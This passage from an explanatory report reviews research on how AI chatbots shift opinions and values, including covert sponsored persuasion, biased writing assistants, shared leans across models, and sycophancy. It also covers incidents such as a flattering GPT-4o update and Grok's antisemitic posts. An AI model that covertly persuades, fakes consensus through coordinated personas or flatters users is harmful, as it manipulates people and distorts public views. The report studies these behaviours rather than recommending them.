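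None of these experiments recorded votes, so any estimate of their effect on an election is rough. If ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20, about 2% of people fall within any one-point band near the middle, so a shift of 0.06 points would move about 0.12% of the population from opposing a policy to supporting it. This assumes that people vote as they answer surveys. Participants may also give the answer they think the researcher wants, although this would hardly explain a difference that lasts for months.

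A chatbot instructed to persuade can greatly change people's actual choices when little is at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive, after secretly marking a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among readers who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% picked a sponsored title, about what chance would predict. Among those who used a chatbot instructed to promote those titles, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered this to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

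But when the researchers then offered a dollar instead of the book, roughly two-thirds of people took the dollar. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they had chosen. An AI that learned people's tastes from their choices would still infer that they liked the sponsor's products.

### Whether persuasion will level off

Some evidence suggests that AI persuasion is already close to a limit. Among models that companies had trained for release, the 2025 experiments found no reliable link between model size and persuasiveness. Personalization and training the best models on records of successful persuasion each add little persuasiveness. Some theories of communication also hold that there are hard psychological limits to how much a person's views will change.

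Reading time limits how much persuasion an AI can gain by making more claims. In the 2026 experiments, going from about 12 claims to 37 added roughly 4 points. If each further tripling added the same amount, the next 4 points would take about 110 claims. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, so tripling the claims would mean about 5,700 words, or 24 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. Few people will read that much political argument from a chatbot.

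Repeated conversations might get round this limit, but nobody has tested this. Suppose someone talks with a persuasive AI once a month for a year, and each conversation has a permanent effect of 1.4 points. If the effects add up, the total after a year is about 17 points, which is more than the immediate effect of any single conversation and would resemble the lasting influence of a television channel. If the AI is merely repeating arguments the person has already heard, the total may stay near 1.4 points, which would be more like the effect of a campaign leaflet.

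Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, expected AI persuasion to have much larger effects than a leaflet. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), she argued that persuasion might become dangerous earlier than other AI abilities because it is profitable and companies can easily collect data on what changes people's minds. She was thinking of systems that people would use heavily and come to trust, such as AI companions. The experiments don't test that case, since they all used short conversations with an unfamiliar partner. They also used a fairly weak form of training, based on tens of thousands of conversations, while a popular company would have billions. Hackenburg and his colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, though they raise this as a possible advantage of human friends over AI.

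### Coordinated AI personas

AI can be used to persuade people who aren't using a chatbot. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues warn that one operator could run thousands of AI personas on social media, each with its own history and style. The personas could join existing communities, adjust their messages based on what works, and coordinate to make a fringe opinion look popular.

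This would change both the reach and the effect per person in the calculation above. Personas reach more people, because they post where people already are and reading a few comments takes much less effort than a 14-minute debate. They would probably affect each reader less, since a conversation persuades more than a fixed message does. If a persona's comment moved each reader by 0.5 points and 40% of that lasted a month, reaching half the population would shift the average by 0.1 points, more than the campaign in the earlier example.

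Personas also mislead people about what others think. Someone who sees fifty accounts agreeing may treat them as fifty separate opinions, but if one operator controls them all, the effective number of people is one. A swarm of personas could change people's ideas of what others approve of even if their own beliefs hardly changed, as happened with the Rwandan radio soap opera. An AI that estimated public opinion from social media would make the same mistake in counting.

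The *Science* article warns about swarms but doesn't measure their effects, and nobody has published a trial showing that a swarm changed a population's views. Hackenburg and his colleagues say there are already reports of campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold text conversations with voters. They expect platforms to make identity checks stricter as AI improves, which would limit how many fake people one operator can run. Those checks would not stop persuasion by an AI that people choose to use, such as the assistant on their phone.

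## Influence from AI that is not trying to persuade

Most people use AI assistants for summaries, emails or help with decisions, and nobody has told the assistant to change their minds. The model may still have a default lean, meaning that its answers tilt one way. Even a slight lean could shift a population's average views, because anyone who asks for ordinary help is exposed to it, while few people would choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot.

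### How help can carry a lean

Any answer includes some considerations and leaves others out. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, imagine someone who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay. The person asks an assistant what to consider, and it gives points on both sides and leaves the choice to them. If it spends four paragraphs on the career and one on the relationship, they may finish reading with the job foremost in their mind, even though no single sentence was unfair.

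An assistant also supplies wording, and psychologists have found that people infer their own attitudes partly from what they do, including what they write. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence to save typing may later take it as a sign of what they think.

A factually accurate account can also be slanted. Two histories of a strike can agree on every date and number while one focuses on the workers' wages and the other on the disruption to the city.

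### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

The earliest large experiment on this kind of influence used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its suggestions word by word. For one group, the researchers had secretly instructed the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other, why it is bad.

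People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The groups also differed in a survey after the writing, in which 45% of the favourable group said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

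Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant's suggestions. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task, plenty of time to write five sentences, still wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side. New arguments in the suggestions don't seem to explain all of it either. If the suggestions had gradually convinced people, their posts should have drifted towards the assistant's view as they went on, but they leaned that way from the first sentence.

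Only 30% of people thought the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it opposed their view, and only 10% did when it agreed with them. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task because they worried that people would then stick to their answers. They asked afterwards what people had thought before the task, and those answers also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations. The assistant may have changed people's memories of their earlier opinions as well as their current opinions.

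*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more experiments by several of the same researchers, which involved 2,582 people in all and were published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an AI assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. The assistant shifted people's views more than the list did, so writing with the AI seems to have an effect beyond that of reading its arguments.

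The assistant's users ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone, on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The shift appeared even among the users, about 30%, who accepted none of the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues had found that people tend to reject suggestions they disagree with, so one would expect this group to be further from the assistant's view than the other users.

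In the other experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks in advance, which removed the weakness in the 2023 design. The assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms and right on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position on all four topics, while the opinions of people who wrote without it did not shift.

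The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in participants' views. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the people who had the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A protection that relies on each person to notice and discount the influence would have failed here.

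The researchers deliberately gave all these assistants a strong slant. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side. The results therefore show how much a tool can influence people without arguing with them, but not how much ordinary tools do. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, who worked on both papers, says it is very plausible that someone will deliberately build a bias into such tools.

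### Default summaries of history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with Wikipedia to measure bias that nobody had asked for. The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account, and others read a summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For some summaries, the researchers told GPT-4o only to act as a historian and teacher. For others, they told it to write from a liberal or a conservative point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

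Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| AI, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| AI, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| AI, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

Across the whole sample, the default summaries moved opinion about half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. But when Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries had no significant effect in any group. Splitting the sample could easily hide an effect this small, but a further analysis comparing the evidence for and against an effect moderately favoured no effect in each group. The evidence for a default effect is therefore thin and comes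 mainly from the whole-sample comparison.

Wikipedia is also an imperfect neutral baseline. If its accounts tilted slightly to the right, a perfectly neutral summary would have produced the same result. Shu and colleagues have some evidence that the lean came from GPT-4o. It tended to frame many similar events in a liberal way, including protests against unions and race riots against Black people, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian.

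The deliberately liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by nearly the same amount, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. Coppock found the same pattern for ordinary political messages. Because all three groups moved in the same direction, averaging their views does not cancel out the shift. The conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives. One explanation Shu and colleagues offer is that a conservative instruction works against the model's own lean and produces less effective text.

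Framing can also push some people away from the view it favours. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change American defence spending while talking with a neutral chatbot or with one of two that framed the choice in terms of particular values. The framed chatbots changed people's budgets without misinformation or open partisanship, but some people whose values clashed with the frame became firmer in their original preference. Such people have negative susceptibility in the model of shared error, so they offset part of the shift.

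### A neutral conversation about a dilemma

Wise and colleagues used a neutral chatbot for comparison. Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked whether a chatbot with neutral instructions has a neutral effect. They measured values, whereas the earlier experiments had measured opinions on particular issues.

The researchers recruited 200 American adults and told them the study was about advice-giving. In each of three rounds, participants read a dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a questionnaire about values. Each dilemma involved a conflict between a person's own interests and their ties to others, and the order of the dilemmas varied between participants. One was about a better-paid job in another city. Another was about an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was about a 23-year-old who had signed a lease two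 hours away, although his family relied on him to pay half the rent and care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

Participants encountered AI only in the second round. A quarter of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, a quarter with Claude and a quarter with Gemini, without knowing which model they had. The last quarter, the control group, read a fixed text that AI had written. All three models had the same instructions to act as a thinking partner, recommend nothing and advocate no values. The instructions didn't name any values. Every conversation began with the same prewritten message, which asked for the main things to consider, and then continued freely until the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

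The questionnaire was the PVQ-RR, a revised version of a survey by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It has 57 short portraits of people with different aims in life, and respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The portraits cover 19 values in four larger groups. What Schwartz calls personal focus combines Openness to Change, which includes independence and new experience, with Self-Enhancement, which includes achievement and power. Social focus combines Conservation, which includes security and tradition, with Self-Transcendence, which is concern for others. Participants rated a different set of 19 portraits in each round, so nobody saw the same one twice.

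The main result was the difference between the two kinds of focus:

score = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

Here O, E, C and T are a person's average ratings for the four groups, in the order given above, and the weights are the numbers of portraits in each group. If someone's averages are 4.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.8, their personal focus is about 3.8 and their social focus 4.4, so their score is about −0.6, on the social side. Rating every portrait a point higher would give the same score, so it measures a person's relative priorities, regardless of how high their ratings are overall.

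All four groups began on the social side. After the conversation, the three groups that had talked with an AI moved to the personal side. Compared with the control group, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT (0.51 standard deviations), 0.38 for Claude (0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (0.37). With only 50 people in each group, the margins of error were wide. The shift for Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.57 points.

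Most of the change came from higher ratings for Self-Enhancement. Ratings for concern for others hardly fell, so people seem to have valued ambition more without caring much less about others. How much they liked or trusted the AI didn't predict how much their ratings changed.

In the third round, everyone spent about six minutes reading a new dilemma and writing advice without AI, and the difference between the groups that had used AI and the control group shrank to almost nothing. The AI groups' scores dropped by 0.20 to 0.27 points, which was not all the way back. Roughly a third of the narrowing came from a 0.11-point rise in the control group's scores.

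### A common shift without detectable convergence

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each person's priorities were from their group's average. Immediately after the conversation, people had moved in a common direction without becoming detectably more alike. By the third round, those who had talked with an AI differed less from one another than the control group did in how strongly they ranked some values above others, though they still disagreed about which values came first.

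The advice they wrote didn't converge either, although each person's conversation affected their wording. The main words in a person's advice overlapped 5 to 7 percentage points more with their own AI's messages than with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. They mostly picked up single words and hardly ever copied phrases. Those who picked up more didn't shift further in their values, so borrowed wording may not explain the shifts.

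The models' messages were much more uniform than the participants'. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum, one model's replies to different people about the same dilemma scored about 0.89 against each other, while the participants' own messages scored between 0.49 and 0.56. Fifty people who wrote quite different things to the same model got much the same considerations back, as one would expect from a common cause.

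### What the control group leaves open

The control group also read AI text, under the same heading and in the same window as the chats. Each text was about 350 words, and AI had combined it from answers by the same three models. The comparison therefore subtracts whatever effect the reading had, so the experiment can't show how far AI moves people compared with having no AI. For example, a result of 0.4 could mean that reading did nothing and conversation moved people by 0.4, or that reading moved them by 0.3 and conversation by 0.7.

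The researchers tried to limit the effect of reading the AI text by having it restate only considerations already in the Reddit post. But the control group's scores drifted upwards during the session. Every group saw AI text, so it is impossible to tell whether the text caused the drift or whether three rounds of dilemmas would have caused it anyway.

The conversation also took about four minutes longer than the reading. Perhaps anyone who spends longer on a job dilemma thinks more about ambition, and a chat with a friend would have had the same effect. The shift would then be real and common to everyone, but it wouldn't come from the model's lean. Rahman and colleagues think the models' own priorities are the most plausible place to look for an explanation. A group that talked with a person, or thought alone for the same time, would help test which explanation is right. The next section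 covers other evidence on whether different models share a lean.

### Sizes and durations

These experiments used different scales and control groups, so the table allows only a rough comparison.

| Experiment | What the AI did | Shift straight after | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Suggested wording for one side | 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations | None |
| *Science Advances*, 2026 | Suggested wording for one side | Nearly half a point from 1 to 5 | None |
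| Shu and colleagues | Summarized history by default | 0.14 standard deviations | None |
| Rahman and colleagues | Discussed a dilemma under neutral instructions | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Nothing detectable one task later |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the shift from the default summaries would be about 2.5 points, compared with 9.4 for the British conversations in which the AI argued for a position. The shift from the biased writing assistants was at least as large as in those conversations, although the assistants only suggested ways to finish people's sentences.

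It's odd that the neutral conversation had the largest effect in standard deviations. This may be partly because priorities are easy to shift briefly. A review of 25 experiments, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found small to medium effects from tasks that deliberately drew attention to particular values. Small trials also tend to overestimate effects. With 50 people in each group, an estimate had to be large, at least about 0.26 points, to be statistically significant.

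The trial was also too small to show that the effect faded completely. A remaining difference of 0.2 points would usually have gone undetected in the third round. That difference is trivial for one person, but in standard deviations it would be larger than the effect of the default summaries.

Even a shift that lasts ten minutes can distort an average if the AI asks its question during that time. Rahman and colleagues warn that a system which learns people's values by talking with them may record priorities that the conversation has made more prominent. If the control group's answers represent people's real priorities, an AI that questioned a million people at the end of such conversations would get an average that was off by 0.31 to 0.43 points. Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.84 before anyone used AI, so asking four to seven randomly chosen people before they talked to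 the AI would be about as accurate.

### Repeated use over months

A short-lived shift in values can also have lasting results through the choices people make during it. People often consult an assistant when they have to decide something. Someone who gives ambition a little more weight for half an hour might accept a job in another city in that time, and would still move there even if their values were back to normal by the weekend.

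The shifts could also build up, as the small weekly effects of a television channel can, if enough of each one remains when the next occurs. If each shift fades completely before the next, the 0.1 points that Shu and colleagues found would stay at 0.1 however often someone used the assistant. If nine-tenths of the effect remains each time, it would grow toward 1 point, a quarter of the scale from extremely conservative to extremely liberal.

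Daniel Karell, the study's senior researcher, calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. That would require much of each effect to last, and the experiment had no follow-up to measure this. The 1-point figure also depends on the hundredth summary moving a reader as much as the first. The questionnaire results from the neutral conversations suggest that changes in priorities prompted by a single discussion may almost disappear within minutes. However, Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, designed to make people care more about others, that still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

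Researchers have followed chatbot users for longer, but mostly to study feelings and relationships. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier projects lasting three to twelve weeks. In a four-week study of ChatGPT, people who spent more time talking with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though this correlation doesn't show which caused which. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people talked with a chatbot once a week for a month and reported how they saw it after each session.

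A 2021 study gives a reason to doubt that influence necessarily grows with use. Participants had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks, and they liked it less and told it less about themselves as the weeks went on. That was an older kind of chatbot, and a useful assistant may hold people's interest better. Liking a chatbot may not matter much to its influence, though, since liking didn't predict who shifted in the dilemma experiment.

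Rahman and colleagues call for studies of whether the shift recurs, weakens with familiarity or accumulates. These studies would share a weakness with the trials of social media feeds, because people who gave up AI for months would still read emails, summaries and posts that others had written with its help.

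## Whether different AI models push people the same way

In the dilemma experiment by Rahman, Sadek and Desai, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal ambition. If AI assistants usually push people in the same direction, someone who distrusts one company and switches to another's assistant will be pushed the same way. If the directions are unrelated, users of different assistants will err in different ways, and averaging their views will remove part of the error.

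A small addition to the earlier model separates the two cases. Write the lean of model j as c + dⱼ, where c is the part that all models have in common and dⱼ is peculiar to that model. If everyone is equally susceptible and a share wⱼ of AI use goes to model j, the average pull on users is

c + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

The peculiarities cancel better when there are many models with evenly divided audiences, but c stays the same however many models there are.

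### How concentrated use is

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). It had 100 million in November 2023 and 500 million in March 2025, according to OpenAI figures listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion users in October 2026, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026), but Google counts people who use it at least once a month, a looser standard than weekly use.

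The table shows how many American adults told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that they ever use each assistant, as reported in *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

| Assistant | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok (xAI) | 8% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6% |
| Character.ai | 3% |

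According to The Next Web (2026), 49% of adults in the same survey used a chatbot, so about nine in ten chatbot users had used ChatGPT. If each assistant's influence is proportional to its number of users, the rule for unequal audiences makes these seven assistants equivalent to about 4.3 equally popular ones. Counting Copilot together with ChatGPT, because it has run largely on OpenAI's models, lowers the figure to 2.9. Both figures assume that the models' leans are unrelated.

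The survey doesn't measure how much time people spend with each assistant, and it leaves out AI that people encounter without opening a chatbot. Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users* reports that AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search engine, had more than a billion monthly users by July 2026. Google may therefore reach as many people as OpenAI.

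The University of Oxford reports that only 10% of people surveyed in 48 countries and territories used chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7%. But people's answers to the value questionnaires in the dilemma experiment shifted after conversations about jobs and leases, so a person can encounter a model's lean without discussing politics.

### Why models resemble one another

Companies first train a language model to predict text, mostly text scraped from the internet, so rival models learn from many of the same pages. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarization, told Schaul (2026) for the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that this data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people.

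Workers then score the model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce answers that score well. If rival companies hire similar workers and give them similar guidelines, they will reward similar answers. A company can also train its model on text written by another company's model. It may do this deliberately, because such text is cheap, or by accident, because the internet text it collects now includes chatbot answers.

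Outsiders can't easily tell how much each of these contributes, because the leading companies keep their training data secret, but models' political answers give a hint. In the *Post*'s test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek argued only for the left on American issues almost as often as OpenAI's did. Arya, which the American social network Gab built to have conservative principles, still gave far more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. Such different companies probably didn't choose the same lean. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs.

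### Shared mistakes

Models that share ingredients should make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions from two public rankings of AI models, one run by the company Hugging Face and one by Stanford University. They compared 349 models on the Hugging Face questions and 71 on the Stanford ones, and counted how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer.

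| Ranking | If models chose wrong answers at random | Actual models |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% |
| Stanford | 33% | 60% |

These results match what would happen if, whenever two models were both wrong, one copied the other's answer between a third and two-fifths of the time and otherwise guessed. Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on the Stanford ones. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Competition to build the most accurate model may therefore make the leading models more alike.

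Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Some wrong options would tempt anyone, and if the official answer is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. This would also help explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. Kim and his co-workers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, but people disagree about such ratings too.

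When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate than each person it replaces. In the earlier example of 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all of them instead follow one assistant that is right 80% of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

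Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. With 20 employers, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. This shows that using different models provides much less variety than independent choices would, though it doesn't measure how often the models were wrong, since some of these applicants may have suited the job badly.

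### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions about values have no official answer, so researchers have also compared what models write when many answers would be acceptable. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations and put 100 of them to more than 70 models. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising".

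Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the scores need a better comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, between 20% and 32% still scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of repetition. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained.

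Nobody in this dispute collected answers from people, which would have shown how much variety to expect. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

The most common answer was the same in both sides' data. When Schaeffer and his co-workers asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In the answers from Jiang's team that they reanalysed, the share was 90.2%. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. A user who wants variety can therefore get some, but most people will probably take the default answer.

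Shared favourites like this are evidence of convergence, but not of a common lean in values.

### Political answers

Political questions allow a more direct test of whether models lean the same way. For the *Post*'s test in June 2026, Schaul asked six models about 30 questions each, with no personalization and a 30-word limit on answers. He recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the results Business Today reported for four of the models.

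| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |

All four models leaned left overall, but by different amounts. Subtracting the right-leaning answers from the left-leaning ones gives a net left lean of 77 points for OpenAI's model, 43 for Claude, and 7 each for Gemini and Grok. The average would be 34 if the models had equal audiences, but it is 47 when weighted by Pew's user numbers, because the most popular assistant has the strongest lean. Even if all of Grok's answers had been purely right-leaning, the weighted average would still be 37 points to the left.

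A 30-word limit makes it hard to present a second side. OpenAI and Google told the *Post* that they couldn't reproduce its one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that few people use its products this way. Sorting answers into left and right is also crude, since The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus. But scientific consensus is a less likely reason that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support.

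Longer answers gave different results. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts about 107 proposals. They used 77 writing tasks, each with neutral, in-favour and against versions, and collected more than 146,000 usable texts. OpenAI's model, the most one-sided in the *Post*'s test, was the most balanced here. On 77 of the 107 proposals, most of its texts were neutral, compared with 43 for Gemini and 9 for Grok. A model's lean evidently depends on the task, so a single test can't measure it. But the two tests differed in the version of OpenAI's model, the country whose issues they covered and the length of the answers, and it is unclear which difference mattered most.

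The researchers calculated each model's average position on every proposal, from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour), and correlated the positions of each pair of models. The average correlation with the other models was between 0.77 and 0.82 for five of the six, and 0.63 for Grok. The average over all pairs is 0.77. If the models' leans were correlated to that degree, six equally popular models would be equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones.

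The true number is probably higher, because the wording of the prompts seems to have caused some of the agreement. The paper's example of a neutral request, an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, invites an argument in favour. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although the two proposals point in opposite political directions. The models may all tend to argue for whatever proposal the user names. That would push supporters and opponents of a reform further apart if each asks about the change they want.

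Grok's position depended more on the politics of the proposal. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on the repeal. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.22, while the other models averaged −0.03. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, notes in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has said he wants Grok to be closer to his views.

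No model was significantly closer to one Swedish party than to another. There were too many texts to read, so a smaller Gemini model classified them, and the researchers hadn't finished checking its classifications against human judgement. That check matters because a model that judges other models tends to accept the mistakes it would have made itself, as Kim and colleagues showed.

### Personalization and flattery

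The models in these tests had no memory of earlier conversations, but a real assistant may. If it adapts its answers to each person's politics, users of the same model will no longer get answers that lean the same way.

In the last four days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Princeton University researchers tested this on the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). A browser extension sent the same election questions from each account twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory was on.

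With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale. When asked for voting advice, it gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasized.

An effect of this size would do little to offset a common lean. Suppose that, without memory, answers leaned 0.5 points towards the Democrats for everyone. With memory on, they would lean towards the Democrats by about 0.6 points for Democrats and about 0.4 points for Republicans, so both groups would still get a Democratic lean. Personalization would give Republicans a Republican lean only if the common Democratic lean were smaller than about 0.1 points.

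The Princeton results are preliminary, and switching memory off doesn't remove all personalization, because a model can often still see the user's name and rough location. ChatGPT may also adapt more strongly to someone who has discussed politics with it for years. Companies have a reason to personalize their models further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible. He added that the solution was to let users personalize it, because people disagree about what neutral means.

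Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right, would push people apart more strongly. Training on human ratings can encourage it, since people often prefer answers that agree with them. If a population is evenly divided over a policy, an assistant that agrees with everyone would move the two sides apart without changing the average, like the polarizing campaign described earlier.

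Flattery could still shift people's other attitudes in the same direction, as angrier feeds could. If the assistant tells everyone they are right, people on both sides may become more certain and less willing to apologize or compromise.

### When one change reaches every user

Companies usually update a model for all their users within days, so a single decision can alter millions of conversations. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, noticeably more flattering. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

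OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The results of automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

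Nobody measured whether those few days changed anyone's opinions. Measuring this would have been difficult, for the same reason that researchers can't estimate the effect of a television channel that arrived everywhere at once.

A company can also change a model's behavior without retraining it. The software starts each conversation with hidden instructions, called the system prompt, which an employee can edit in minutes. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt had added an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts and tighten its checks.

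In July, xAI changed the instructions again, this time officially, and told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and later blamed a software change that had made Grok copy the tone of extremist users.

Having several competing companies limits the damage in such cases. Grok's new instructions, for example, had no effect on people who used ChatGPT or Claude. In the formula above, each incident suddenly changed one model's peculiarity dⱼ, which affects the population's average only in proportion to that model's share of use. By Pew's 2026 figures, the same edit to ChatGPT would have reached about five times as many Americans.

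OpenAI and xAI reversed these changes quickly because the answers were so strange that users complained in public. Users would probably not have complained about a slight change in emphasis, like the one the Princeton researchers needed 160 accounts and two AI judges to detect.

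## How social networks and retraining can amplify a small bias

A bias in an AI model's answers can grow even if it is too small for users to notice. Users repeat what they have read to friends and followers, and companies train new models partly on what people have written. Either process can bring the bias back to the same users, slightly stronger each time. Researchers have measured some of these steps but have studied others only in theoretical models.

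### How crowds respond to one another's guesses

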